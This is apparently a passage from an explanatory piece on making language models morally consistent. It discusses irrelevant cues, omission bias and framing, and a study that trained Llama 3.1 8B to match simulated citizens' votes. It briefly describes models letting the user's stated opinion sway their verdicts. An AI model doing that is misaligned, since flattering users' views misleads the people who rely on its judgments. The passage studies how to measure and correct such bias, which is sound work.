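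A model that resists these cues may not have learned to ignore irrelevant features in general. To test that, engineers could train a model to ignore the user's opinion and then measure its bias towards inaction or its preference for the first option. They would also need pairs in which the change does matter, to check that the model still responds to relevant facts. For example, adding "I think I was right to take the car" should not affect the verdict, but adding "She had told me I could take the car" should.

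Copying the answer from one prompt to another is also the wrong way to fix some moral inconsistencies. In the dilemma with the deer, a consistent judge gives opposite answers to "Will you ask your friend to do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?". Training a model to answer "no" to both because it answered "no" to the first would entrench its omission bias. The target for the second question would need to be the reverse of the answer to the first, so the engineers must know how the two questions are related. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, neither wording is a neutral version whose answer could serve as the target.

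Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the target from outside the model. They had a larger model play groups of American citizens with realistic backgrounds, recorded how each group voted on pairs of outcomes, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. Llama's agreement with the majority on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell visibly. But the new pairs came from the same 373 outcomes as the training pairs. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions, so the model had to fill in missing cells of a table whose rows and columns had appeared in training, as the small networks did with modular addition.
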